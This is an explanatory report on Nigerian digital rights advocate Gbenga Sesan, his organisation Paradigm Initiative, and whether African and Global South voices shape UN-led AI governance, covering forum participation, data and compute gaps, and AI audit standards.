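# Gbenga Sesan on African and Global South Inclusion in AI Governance

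## Who Gbenga Sesan is and where AI rules are discussed

Gbenga Sesan is a Nigerian engineer and digital rights advocate. He founded and directs Paradigm Initiative, a non-profit that trains young Africans in computing and campaigns for online rights such as privacy and free expression. In 2022 the UN Secretary-General appointed him to a panel that advises the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), the UN's open annual meeting on internet and digital policy.

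AI governance means the laws, standards and international agreements through which governments and others try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Paradigm Initiative is one of many groups arguing that people in the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) should help write those rules. It is part of civil society, the UN's usual term for organisations that are neither government nor business.

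### From computer training to digital rights

In *The Paradigm Initiative Story*, Sesan (2025) starts the organisation's history in 1991, at his secondary school in Idoani, a small town in southern Nigeria. Visitors had donated two computers, and the principal made room for them in half of his office. When Sesan, then 13, went to see them, the teacher in charge told him that computers were "not for people like you". A classmate whose father was a professor of mathematics had already used them and had a computer at home. Thieves later stole both of the school's machines. Sesan writes that he decided to learn computing and then teach it to other young people, so that no one could turn them away as the teacher had done to him.

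Sesan tells this story more than thirty years later to explain the organisation he founded, but one detail is relevant to the later argument about AI. The school had far too few computers, and someone also decided who was fit to use them, letting in the boy from the professor's family.

Sesan went to Obafemi Awolowo University in 1995 to study electronic and electrical engineering. The university limited each student to 30 minutes on its internet-connected computers, and he signed in under variations of his name to get more time. In 2001 he won a web developers' contest that made him Nigeria's "Information Technology Youth Ambassador" and paid for a training tour of universities. Paradigm Initiative Nigeria began that year as a name for the volunteer work he did with friends.

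He joined UN discussions almost as early. In May 2002 he spoke in Bamako, Mali, at a regional meeting for the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN conference on how computing and the internet were changing societies. He then joined the summit's youth caucus. He and a colleague, Titi Akinsanmi, led a campaign that trained more than 400 young Nigerians in eight states and the capital territory, explained the summit to them and gathered their views to present there.

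For several years Sesan did this while working at Junior Achievement of Nigeria, an education charity, where he ran a free computer training centre that Microsoft funded. He resigned in February 2007, put $4,000 of savings into a training project in Ajegunle, a poor district of Lagos, and finished legally registering the organisation in December 2008. A $500,000 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation later helped the organisation extend its work to the south-east and north-west of Nigeria. In 2017, after Sesan had tried and failed to step down as executive director, the organisation changed from a national body to a regional one. His biography at the Internet Governance Forum lists offices in Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Business Hallmark's *Paradigm Initiative Engages Over 1,300 Stakeholders in Digital Rights Drive Across Africa* (2026) reports the organisation's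 claim that it dealt with more than 1,300 people in 11 African countries in the second quarter of 2026, though this count of activity is little evidence of results.

Over time, the work expanded from access to rights. Computer training alone is not enough, because people who get online can then be spied on, censored or cut off. Paradigm Initiative now publishes studies on topics such as the spread of surveillance technology in Africa, and runs AI courses for journalists, lawyers and teachers.

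The money for this work comes largely from outside Africa. Sesan thanks funders including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the Ford Foundation, the Dutch government and the US Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. A leading African voice on technology rules therefore depends partly on American technology companies and on donors in rich countries, which matters when considering whom that voice represents. The list is not evidence that funders choose the organisation's positions.

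### His appointments, and which of them he still holds

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the ten members of the first IGF Leadership Panel on 16 August 2022, with Sesan in the civil society seat. Development Diaries' *Paradigm Initiative’s Sesan Gets UN Appointment* reported that Sesan said he was honoured and looked forward to influencing digital policy globally. His reported remarks do not mention AI. The other members included Vint Cerf, a co-designer of the internet's basic protocols, who chairs the panel, and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, its vice-chair. The panel gives the IGF strategic advice, publicises its work, helps to raise money for it and carries its results to other bodies, but has no power to make policy.

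It is unclear whether Sesan still sits on the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) Leadership Panel, though most profiles suggest he does. The IGF's *IGF Leadership Panel Members* page still listed him in July 2026, but the page may be out of date. It named Carol Roach as chair of the committee that plans the IGF's programme, while the IGF's *2026 MAG announced* notice names Jennifer Chung. Panel terms last two years. The page also lists Norway's representative as host of the 2025 meeting, so Sesan almost certainly served beyond a first term ending in 2024. Counting from August 2022, a second term would have ended in August 2026, and no public notice of a renewal or departure has been found.

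In his other international role, Sesan has been a member of the Scientific Panel on Global Standards for AI Auditing at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research body. An AI audit is a structured check of whether a system does what its makers claim and what harm it may cause. IPIE's profile, *'Gbenga Sesan*, lists him as a member but gives no start or end date, so it is unclear whether he still is.

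Sesan's clearest current appointment is at the Standards Organisation of Nigeria, the national standards body. Its committee on digitally delivered services elected him chair for three years in September 2025, according to Techeconomy's *‘Gbenga Sesan Gets New Appointment* (2025). The committee works towards common Nigerian positions on national, West African, African and international standards. Sesan previously served on two Nigerian presidential committees, one in 2006 on merging the oversight of computing, telecoms and broadcasting, and one in 2013 on broadband.

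### The forums, and who decides in them

WSIS, the summit Sesan joined as a young man, is the oldest of the UN processes that now deal with AI. It met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005, where governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a new forum for discussing internet policy. That became the IGF, which first met in 2006. It is a multistakeholder forum, where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts speak as equals. The European Internet Forum describes a meeting with "no negotiated outcome" that informs people with policy-making power elsewhere. AI has become a regular subject there. CADE's *IGF MAG approves four Policy Networks for 2026* lists it among the four topics that the organisers chose for that year's year-round policy networks.

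For its first twenty years the IGF ran on temporary mandates, the last of them a ten-year extension from December 2015. Its future was therefore a main question for WSIS+20, the UN's twenty-year review of the summit. The Leadership Panel had campaigned for permanence. In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), of 17 December 2025, member states made the IGF a permanent UN forum with a secretariat inside the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. They postponed the important question of funding and invited the Secretary-General to propose a way to fund the forum sustainably. At a session recorded in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025* (2025) transcript, Cerf said that the Leadership Panel had increased voluntary funding, though not by as much as he would like.

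Member states also called on the IGF to arrange a dialogue among governments, with everyone else taking part, but gave it no authority to make rules. The UN General Assembly acknowledged that stakeholders from developing countries, "particularly African countries", need measures to make their participation in internet governance more effective. The wording is diplomatic and gives no figures, but it shows that governments themselves accept there is a problem. The first meeting since the decision will take place in Africa, in Nairobi, from 14 to 18 December 2026, as EDRi's *IGF 2026* notes.

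AI has a larger place in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. It has five objectives:

1. Close all digital divides, and speed up progress on the UN's development goals.
2. Widen inclusion in the digital economy, and the benefits people draw from it.
3. Foster an open and safe digital space that protects human rights.
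4. Advance responsible and fair ways of governing data.
5. Improve the international governance of AI "for the benefit of humanity".

Under the fifth objective, governments endorsed "full and equal representation" for every country, especially developing ones. For stakeholders in general, including companies, academics and campaigners, they endorsed only "meaningful participation", which the text does not define. Many groups took part in consultations on the Compact, but governments adopted the text. Other organisations may endorse it voluntarily and contribute to a review in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Compact covers only civilian technology, and its commitments are political and not enforceable in court.

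Two new bodies came out of that fifth objective. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set the rules for both in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. Each year they summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a report. It must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive", which means they may describe a problem but not tell governments what to do about it. The Secretary-General proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from any country or employer.

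The scientific panel's first members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and began their term in February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Eight of the 40 people on the United Nations' *Panel Members* list come from African countries, and four of them hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Sesan is not a member. The Nigerian member is Rita Orji, a computer scientist who works in Canada. Ressa, the vice-chair of Sesan's IGF panel, is one of the scientific panel's two co-chairs.

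The other new body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days where governments and others discuss how to govern AI and hear the scientists' report. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In the programme reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the main opening debate gave governments two hours and the multistakeholder segment one, followed by thematic sessions.

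The Geneva meeting ended with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs, the diplomats Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may produce more. Under the UN General Assembly's rules, its co-chairs will consult governments, which will try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Other participants can send in contributions. The Assembly encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries but did not require it.

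In all of these bodies, many more people may speak than may decide. Sesan can speak at the IGF, but only member states adopt General Assembly resolutions. Because 54 of the 193 members are African, African governments have a formal say in those texts that African campaigners lack. None of the texts is binding law. Binding rules on AI come from national legislatures and the European Union, so even full participation in every UN forum would give Africans influence over principles and priorities, but only indirect influence over the laws companies must obey.

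### What Sesan has said about AI, and what others have said

Sesan has made few recorded statements on AI. The last chapter of his 2025 book, written in his own name, has headings that follow the five objectives of the Compact and a section of about a page on AI. That section can be cited as his view, but it gives little basis for attributing a detailed position on AI to him, and no statement by him can be found on many of the questions in this field.

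His organisation, Paradigm Initiative, has produced much more. Its listed AI work begins in 2021 with a map of who regulates, uses or builds AI in Nigeria. The list also includes a 2022 policy brief on Kenya, a 2025 study of AI law in seven countries, most of them in East Africa, and submissions to the UN human rights office and the WSIS+20 review. Staff researchers and outside partners do this kind of work, so it shows what the organisation stands for under Sesan's direction rather than what he has written or said himself.

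Expert panels have also published work jointly. The IGF Leadership Panel has written papers on the internet its members want and on the IGF's future, and the IPIE panel has studied AI audits. When a former president of Estonia, a telecoms executive from the Gulf and a Nigerian campaigner can all sign a text, their differences give it some weight but also make it poor evidence of what any one of them thinks. Similarly, the Internet Governance Forum's transcript of the June 2025 session on the IGF's future does not name Sesan among the panellists introduced at the start, so the arguments that Cerf and others made there are evidence of their views, not his.

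Together, these sources make a case based on three claims. The first is that Africans are largely missing from the making of AI rules. The second is that unequal access to data and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems need) makes their absence harmful. The third is that the rules should start from human rights duties and include remedies for people whose rights are breached.

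## Whether African voices are missing from AI rule-making

### Sesan's own words on taking part

Sesan described his hopes for African participation in a May 2025 speech about the internet in general. He was speaking in Abuja at the West African IGF, one of the regional meetings that feed into the global forum. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WAIGF Opening Ceremony & Keynote* (2025), he hoped West African countries' "own agenda" would pass from Abuja to the African meeting in Tanzania a week later, and then to the global IGF in Norway in June.

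He also said that for many years people went to the IGF, talked, released documents and went home, and that the discussions never reached their parliaments, so no laws followed. Paradigm Initiative had helped bring legislators to Abuja for that reason, and a moderator said they came from ten West African countries. Sesan told the meeting that he would not pretend everything was all right in West Africa. On this account, Africans lose influence partly at home, when nobody turns what they discussed into law. He did not mention AI, though several other speakers did.

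Sesan proposed a session with a similar aim, listed on Sessionize as *Advancing West Africa’s Digital Future through the Global Digital Compact*. He wanted West African governments, companies and campaigners to identify regional priorities and recommend ways to bring their perspectives into the Compact. Governments had adopted the Compact by then, so the session could affect how countries carried it out but not its contents. The description does not mention AI either.

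The main session he co-moderated on the IGF's future, at the forum's 2024 meeting, offers even less evidence of his views on this question. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Main Session 4*, he asks the panel questions and calls on speakers. He did remark that speakers kept returning to the national and regional forums, and he called that "really critical". The direct call for more voices from the Global South came from Kurtis Lindquist, the head of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses.

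The last chapter of his book, "Charting the Future: Collaborations for the Global South", deals with AI. Its headings closely follow the Compact's objectives except on AI, where the Compact aims to improve international governance and Sesan's heading is the broader "Making Artificial Intelligence Work for the Good of All", which doesn't mention governance. In the book's introduction, he says the chapter describes how Paradigm Initiative's work will contribute to the Compact and what Global South organisations could achieve together. In July 2025 he expected that Paradigm Initiative's first staff from outside Africa would probably come from Brazil and India. The emphasis is on cooperation between organisations, and he doesn't say in the heading or summary who should write the rules for AI, though his colleagues do take a position on that.

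### The argument his colleagues make

In *Locked Out of the AI Revolution*, Sani Suleiman, then a programmes officer at Paradigm Initiative, argues that Africa has historically received communication technologies from abroad together with the rules attached to them. Social media users everywhere, for example, live under terms of service rooted in American law. Suleiman expected AI to follow the same pattern and foresaw little African involvement in the AI governance process that the G7 had just launched in Hiroshima. The brief carries a 2021 copyright date but treats the G7 summit of May 2023 as recent, so it must date from 2023.

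The example does not quite support the conclusion, because companies wrote those terms of service and more African diplomats at the UN would not have changed them. Suleiman also traces much of Africa's absence to causes within the continent, such as poor connectivity, little money for research and governments without AI policies. Suleiman counted about 35 African countries that relied on data protection law alone to regulate AI.

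Suleiman wanted the African Union to draw up a common programme on AI and lead the campaign for a say in global rules. African governments have since done part of this. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, count about 13 African countries with national strategies or draft policies by July 2025. It is less fair now than it was in 2023 to describe Africa as passively receiving other people's rules.

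Thobekile Matimbe, who manages Paradigm Initiative's partnerships, made a more specific case on 19 March 2026, saying that governments, large technology companies and wealthier regions should not shape AI governance alone. CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for Global South role in AI governance dialogue* places her statement "at" the Global Dialogue, which must mean one of the consultations before the July meeting in Geneva. She welcomed the UN's encouragement to donors to pay for travel, but warned that participation would stay limited unless Global South civil society groups had the money to attend. Her most demanding point, reported in CADE's *Paradigm Initiative calls for stronger Global South participation in AI governance discussions*, was that these groups should help set priorities, not merely comment once others have fixed the agenda.

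People give at least three reasons for including Africans and often conflate them, but the reasons justify different things.

One reason is fairness, because people who bear the burdens of a technology should have a say in its rules. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which sent the UN its own submission for the Global Dialogue, points to Africans who mine the minerals that AI hardware needs and who label the data used to train AI systems. If fairness is the reason, these people need a part in the decision even when someone else can describe their interests accurately.

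Another reason to include Africans is their knowledge. Ndung’u (2026), in *Empowering Africa’s Youth in the Age of AI*, argues that debates on AI governance concentrate on regulation, safety and accountability and neglect the schools, families and languages through which young Africans encounter the technology. This is a large omission, since nearly 60% of Africans are under 25. But a well-researched report could fill it without giving any African a role in making the rules, so the need for knowledge is a strong reason to consult Africans but a weaker reason to share power with them.

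The last is legitimacy. Lindquist told the 2024 IGF session that rules must reflect the needs of internet users everywhere for people to trust the process. On this view, Africans should visibly take part even when the text would have been the same without them. Matimbe's demand for a role in setting the agenda rests mainly on fairness and legitimacy, since an expert can supply knowledge at any stage.

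### Counting who attends and who decides

Whether Africans are missing depends largely on what one counts. The table covers two recent meetings and three agreements. The figures for the India AI Impact Summit come from Nalwoga's *India AI Impact Summit*, an article for the African internet policy group CIPESA. Okolo and Raji's figures run to July 2025.

| Meeting or agreement | African participation | Binding on states? | Source |
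|---|---|---|---|
| India AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | Two heads of state, and ministers from four other countries; 11 African countries endorsed the declaration | No | Nalwoga |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026 | Unknown share of 163 national delegations | No | CADE |
| Africa Declaration on AI, Kigali, April 2025 | 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed it | No | Okolo and Raji |
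| AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Egypt is the only African adherent named | No | Okolo and Raji |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024 | No African signatory | Yes, on those that ratify it | Okolo and Raji |

African governments signed up in large numbers only in Kigali, where an African government was the host and the text is not binding. Far fewer signed up to the non-binding texts from India and the OECD, and none to the one binding treaty. Okolo and Raji name five Latin American countries that helped to negotiate that treaty and no African ones. This is the best evidence for the claim that Africans are missing from AI rule-making. However, the treaty comes from a European organisation and countries outside Europe may sign it, so some African governments may have chosen not to.

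Nalwoga calls the India summit a missed opportunity. The two African heads of state who attended came from Mauritius and Seychelles, among the continent's smallest countries, and the African ministers came from Rwanda, Kenya, Egypt and Togo. She writes that African campaigners, academics and business leaders were largely sidelined at an event meant to promote cooperation within the Global South. Of the 92 countries at the summit, 11 African countries gave their endorsement, which she thinks is a sign that the organisers consulted Africans too little or chose priorities that did not suit them. The number may also be low because few African governments attended, but Nalwoga gives no total for African delegations, so her figures can't show whether this is the reason. She also reports that Rwanda co-chaired the summit's working group on human capital, which gave it more influence than a head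 count would show.

The published attendance figures for Geneva give no African total, but one can work out a minimum. If all 163 delegations came from the UN's 193 member states, 30 states stayed away. Even if all 30 were African, 24 of Africa's 54 governments attended, and the true number is probably much higher. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions before the meeting came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent in more than any other group. That is a better showing than at most international meetings on AI, though Asia and Africa hold more than three-quarters of the world's people, and the combined figure does not show how much came from Africa.

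Large percentages for "developing countries" have the same weakness. At a separate AI Governance Dialogue in July 2025, run by the UN's telecommunications agency, the host said 76% of attendees came from developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025). That category includes China and India as well as Malawi, so the figure doesn't show how many attendees came from Africa.

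Neither of the Geneva co-chairs was African, and the UN's page on the Dialogue lists diplomats from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs for 2027, but four appointments are too few to show a pattern. The UN's scientific panel has eight members from African countries, a fifth of the total, which is close to Africa's share of the world's population.

African voices can also be missing for several different reasons. Some Africans can't get visas. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions that reviewed the Geneva meeting asked the UN to help people from the Global South obtain them. Others can't afford to attend regularly. Nalwoga lists the cost of attending among Africa's difficulties, along with unfinished national policies and weak coordination between governments, companies and campaigners. Those who do attend may have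 little opportunity to take part. The coalitions complained that they had few chances in Geneva to deal directly with governments, and asked for more plenary speaking roles for civil society groups from developing countries. Travel grants would help more people attend but wouldn't give them a larger role in the meetings.

The claim that Africans are largely missing is too strong for attendance at UN meetings, but much more accurate for binding agreements and for civil society's access to the governments that negotiate. Organisers could answer most of the remaining questions by publishing attendance and speaking time by country and type of organisation.

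### Whether a seat brings influence

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still doubt that attendance matters. The leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, and Aneja and Gupta note that the United States was absent from Geneva. They argue that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room does not remove the differences in power between them. Okolo and Raji say that the products of companies such as Google, OpenAI and Baidu become the standard that everyone else has to work with. They also describe how European Union rules spread to countries that had no part in writing them.

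Suleiman answers that Africa has bargaining power it rarely uses. It has the world's youngest population, so it has many of the people who will buy and use technology for decades. Suleiman wants African governments to use that market to insist on better terms. This could work if they acted together, since a company can ignore one small country more easily than a continent. The 49 endorsements in Kigali show that African governments can agree on general aims, but endorsing a declaration requires almost nothing of them. Suleiman also gives no example of a company that changed its behaviour under this kind of pressure.

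The Geneva meeting allows a rough test of influence, because one can compare what Africans asked for with what the co-chairs reported. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging:

- AI holds promise for development if its risks are weighed and countries build their own capacity, not just access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
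- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Matimbe's statement and the Observatory's submission both raise these themes. But the Observatory also asked for a global fund for computing power, agreed limits on what AI may be used for, enforceable minimum standards and a way for people harmed by AI to obtain redress, and none of these appears among the four areas. The areas therefore cover African groups' general concerns but not their costly or enforceable demands. The overlap is weak evidence of the groups' influence, because governments had already put most of these themes in the Compact in 2024.

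Better evidence would require tracing particular proposals from the people who made them to the final text. The Observatory wants the organisers to track and publish whose input shaped the decisions. A good text to try this on would be the "common understandings" that governments will try to agree in New York in May 2027. If it contains wording that first appeared in African submissions, and was not already in earlier UN texts, the sceptic's case becomes much weaker.

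### Who should speak for Africans

Paradigm Initiative's own publications emphasize different actors. Suleiman gives the leading role to the African Union and national governments. Matimbe objects to leaving the rules to governments alone and focuses on civil society.

The argument for governments is that they have formal authority and can sign agreements, whereas campaigners have neither power and are not elected. After Sesan's speech in Abuja, a moderator thanked him for his work as "the main Africa representative" in the global IGF, but the UN Secretary-General appointed him to a civil society seat. The same people may also take part in open forums repeatedly. When the Cuban official Juan Fernández asked for a show of hands at the 2024 IGF session, most of the audience had attended more than two of the annual meetings, and he said government representatives were a minority "as usual".

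The argument for civil society is that some African governments themselves threaten the rights in question and can't be relied on to report the harm they do. Groups like Paradigm Initiative also ask for less than the objection assumes. Matimbe wants a part in setting the agenda, and there is no demand for a vote in CADE's reports of her statement. A group doesn't have to claim to represent a whole population to usefully raise a problem that a government would rather leave out.

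Sesan's approach in Abuja points to a compromise, because legislators are elected, can pass laws and need not belong to the governing party. The Observatory proposes another, in which states put forward regional positions based on consultation at home. A submission under an African organisation's name may still reflect several kinds of interest, depending on who was consulted. Of the 44 people the Observatory lists in its own consultation, five worked for Meta or Google, two worked for African governments, and none came from Paradigm Initiative. The Observatory publishes this list and argues openly for involving the companies that build AI.

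Surveys could show which of these speakers is closer to the public and where each differs from it. Researchers could ask people in several African countries what they want from AI rules, then compare the answers with what their governments and campaigners submitted to the UN. The Observatory also warns that French- and Portuguese-speaking Africans often go unheard even when Africa is represented.

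### Detailed rules, or a few firm limits

People also disagree about what Africans should ask for once they take part. The Observatory wants broad principles, examples of good practice and flexible frameworks that each country can adapt, rather than detailed global rules. It also wants a few firm limits grounded in human rights, ideally in a global convention. It argues that flexibility is needed because African countries differ from Europe, and from each other, in their economies and institutions. Okolo and Raji report similar worries from critics of the spread of European rules, who doubt that poorer countries can enforce laws designed for richer ones.

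One objection to flexibility is that it suits governments and companies that would rather do nothing. The Observatory partly supports this objection when it describes the lack of a coherent institutional framework, including enforceable standards, as the most significant challenge in Africa. In the same submission, it asks the UN to mandate minimum standards that are "globally acceptable and enforceable".

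The two positions are compatible if all countries accept a few binding limits and decide the rest for themselves. The Observatory does not say exactly which limits would be binding, or who would enforce them. Comparing African countries that copy European rules with those that write looser ones of their own would help, provided the comparison measured what regulators did and not only what the laws contain.

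If most rules stay national, as this preference implies, Africans lose more by missing the short negotiation over firm limits than by missing a long one over details, because the limits would apply to everybody.

### Whether forums without binding power are worth the effort

African organisations have little money and few specialists, and someone who spends a week in Geneva can't spend it working on a bill at home. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms discussed at the Global Dialogue, and that the difficulty now is getting anyone to act. Khaled Fattah, a cyber security expert, warned at the 2024 IGF session that the forum would remain a "talking shop" unless it found a way to reach conclusions. Sesan, who has taken part in these meetings for more than twenty years, made a milder form of the same criticism when he complained about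 documents that never reached parliaments.

Vint Cerf replied at the same session that the IGF can't solve every problem, but it can define a problem well and identify the body that should deal with it. This could save countries with few AI specialists a good deal of work. Aneja and Gupta criticize the Dialogue but do not want to abandon it. They suggest it could give regulators and campaigners practical tools, such as standards for government purchasing and systems for reporting incidents, which countries could use without waiting for a treaty. They also want permanent regional meetings with their own budgets, which would cost African participants less to attend.

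Sesan's remedy is to connect the forums to bodies that do make law, and researchers could test whether it works. Legislators from ten West African countries attended a meeting in Abuja in 2025. Researchers could check whether the bills those legislators later sponsored include proposals discussed there, and compare them with bills from colleagues who did not attend. If they found no difference after several years, Paradigm Initiative would probably do better to spend the money on lobbying parliaments directly.

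## Unequal data and computing power, and AI systems built elsewhere

Being left out of rule-making does more harm if the technology in question serves the absent people badly. The argument that AI does serve Africans badly has four steps:

1. Little of the data that AI systems learn from comes from Africa or is in African languages.
2. Little of the world's compute is in Africa, and it costs Africans more relative to their incomes.
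3. Companies elsewhere therefore design most AI systems, and test them mainly on people outside Africa.
4. Africans then use these systems, or officials and employers use them on Africans, although nobody has properly checked whether they work in local languages and conditions.

Sesan has made no known statement of his own on any of these steps. The talks he has proposed, listed on Sessionize, cover internet access, data governance and local content, but not training data or compute. His colleague Sani Suleiman has written about the lack of data and about imported systems. The point about testing is a joint finding of the audit panel on which Sesan sat. Most of the evidence on compute comes from people outside Paradigm Initiative. The worry is common, though. In ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), African participants said that limited compute and the under-representation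 of their languages could sideline the continent.

### How little text there is in African languages

Language models learn from patterns in very large collections of text, so they have less to learn from in languages that people seldom write online. *MWC25 Kigali* (2025), from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, reports that fewer than 0.1% of online resources are in African languages, compared with 53% in English. Africans also write a great deal in English, French and Portuguese, so the 0.1% figure understates how much of the internet comes from them. It is a better guide to how little text is available for training models in languages such as Hausa or Zulu.

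Suleiman warns that algorithms from abroad may use data that leaves out large parts of the African population or is biased against them, but gives no example. Salami (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development*, gives several, but not all are sound. One is hate-speech software that labels African languages as toxic, but the 2019 research cited for this was about African American English on Twitter. Another is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that Salami says tested its tools in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017 before using them in Britain and the United States. The British and American votes were in 2016, so the Kenyan election can't have been a test for them. Salami's best example is facial recognition that fails on Black faces, since African states buy surveillance systems that use it. But the study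 behind that example dates from 2018, and companies have since replaced the software.

A model trained on little text in a language is likely to make mistakes in it, but the shortage alone doesn't show how many, because the model can apply some of what it learned in English. To measure the mistakes, researchers have to give a specific model the same tasks in, say, Hausa and English, and repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. Neither Suleiman nor GSMA reports such a comparison, so their evidence points to a likely cause of harm but doesn't show how much harm there is.

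### How little compute there is, and what it costs

Africa has 18% of the world's people and less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to GSMA. Training AI also requires large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2026), in *Take the Train*, count up to 35 supercomputers in 11 African countries, most designed for work such as weather forecasting.

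They compare these machines with one Nvidia server from 2024, which has eight GPUs and is rated at 72 to 144 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Morocco's Toubkal, which once ranked 316th in the world, was rated at 3.15 petaflops before upgrades that may have brought it to about 60. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Toubkal's original rating measures the high-precision calculations that scientists need, while Nvidia's measures less precise ones that are good enough for AI. But the gap is still very large, because companies such as Meta own tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced GPUs.

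GSMA's undated article *Bridging the new digital divide* puts the price of a GPU at 75% of yearly GDP per person in Kenya and 69% in Senegal. Kenya's GDP per person is roughly $2,000, so the 75% must refer to a card that costs about $1,500. Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for as much as $40,000, or about 20 years of Kenya's GDP per person.

Africans can rent GPUs over the internet instead, but pricing and payment methods are obstacles. Cloud companies mostly charge in dollars, so Nigerians pay more when the naira falls. The companies also usually expect a bank card. Manouan and colleagues note that only about 4% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card in 2021, and that few cloud companies accept the mobile phone payments that Africans use far more.

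The most widely repeated figure on access comes from Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa’s AI talent has the compute power*. Of the 11,000 data scientists they analysed on Zindi, a platform for AI competitions that Lee founded, about 1% had GPUs at their workplace and 4% paid to rent them. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or a free Google service. Zindi's members probably include many learners, and Tsado and Lee give no comparable figure for data scientists in rich countries.

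Africans also lack 7 million hours of GPU time for training models over three years, according to the World Economic Forum. About 270 GPUs running continuously would supply that. Cassava Technologies, an African company, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs in several countries for about $720 million, and all 12,000 could supply it in under a month. Either the estimate leaves out most of what Africans would do with more compute, or the shortage that holds back today's researchers would be fairly cheap to fix. Training models to compete with the largest American and Chinese ones would take far more compute.

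### How a good test score can hide a bad system

The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time for most users and 70% of the time for speakers of one language. If those speakers make up 1% of the test, the overall score is

0.99 × 95% + 0.01 × 70% = 94.75%.

The system would still score 94.05% if it got every question in that language wrong, so a buyer who sees only this score would have almost no sign of the failure.

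Now suppose a company sells the system in a place where 60% of users speak that language. It is right

0.40 × 95% + 0.60 × 70% = 80%

of the time. The system has not changed, but mistakes have risen from about 5 in every 100 answers to 20.

Testers could catch this by reporting a separate score for each language. They would also need more questions, since 1% of a 1,000-question test is only ten questions, too few for a reliable score. Somebody who speaks the language has to write and mark the new questions, which is a practical reason to involve Africans in testing, whoever builds the model.

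### The audit panel's remedy

The audit panel at the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) proposed a broader remedy. Its 16 members first reviewed 78 articles, 21 industry documents and the policies of 20 countries, according to the review's abstract in beSpacific's *Global Approaches to Auditing Artificial Intelligence*. IPIE (2024) reported that most audits took place in North America and Europe, examined effects there and appeared in English. This is good evidence that published audits neglect Africa, though companies may also run tests they don't publish. The panel found that developers restrict what outside auditors can see, while in-house auditors see more but may not publish the results. It later reported in IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) that current audits rarely involve independent auditors, provide enough evidence or account for global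 effects.

The panel recommended four standards, which IPIE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out:

- Auditors should be independent, and qualified to judge social and environmental risks as well as technical ones.
- They should have full access to the model, its data and information about its risks.
- They should allow for different cultures and conditions, especially in the Global South.
- They should publish their findings, so that the people affected can have a say in what happens next.

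The panel also wanted audits to cover the whole supply chain, from the mining of rare-earth minerals in Africa to the development of models in Asia. Testing a finished model can't show how a mine treats its workers or what a company pays the people who prepare the data. Salami cites reports that some Kenyans who removed violent and illegal material for the outsourcing company Sama earned as little as $1.50 an hour. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025) quotes the panel as writing that auditors still give too little attention to insecure work and to Indigenous peoples' control of their data.

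Before publishing these standards, the panel had pressed the UN to take audits seriously. In IPIE's *AI Audits Key to Governance* (2024), the panel welcomed *Governing AI for Humanity*, an interim report published in December 2023 by an advisory body to the Secretary-General. But it objected that the report never mentioned audits, which it considered essential to enforcing any rules. This objection applies to the interim report, not the final one of September 2024. The panel asked for shared principles with room for local variation, and for legal protection for academics and journalists who carry out independent audits. It also wanted audits to hold companies accountable to the public, not just check their compliance with technical criteria. IPIE also presented itself as the independent scientific body that the UN was looking for, but governments later created their own.

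An audit that met the panel's standards would probably catch the fault in the illustration. However, the standards are voluntary, developers can refuse access, and an audit that covers everything from the mine to the chatbot would be slow and expensive. Poorer countries would also struggle to do such audits themselves. Partnership on AI's *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) lists investments they need to make first, including skills, infrastructure and lasting funding, which are much the same things they lack for building AI.

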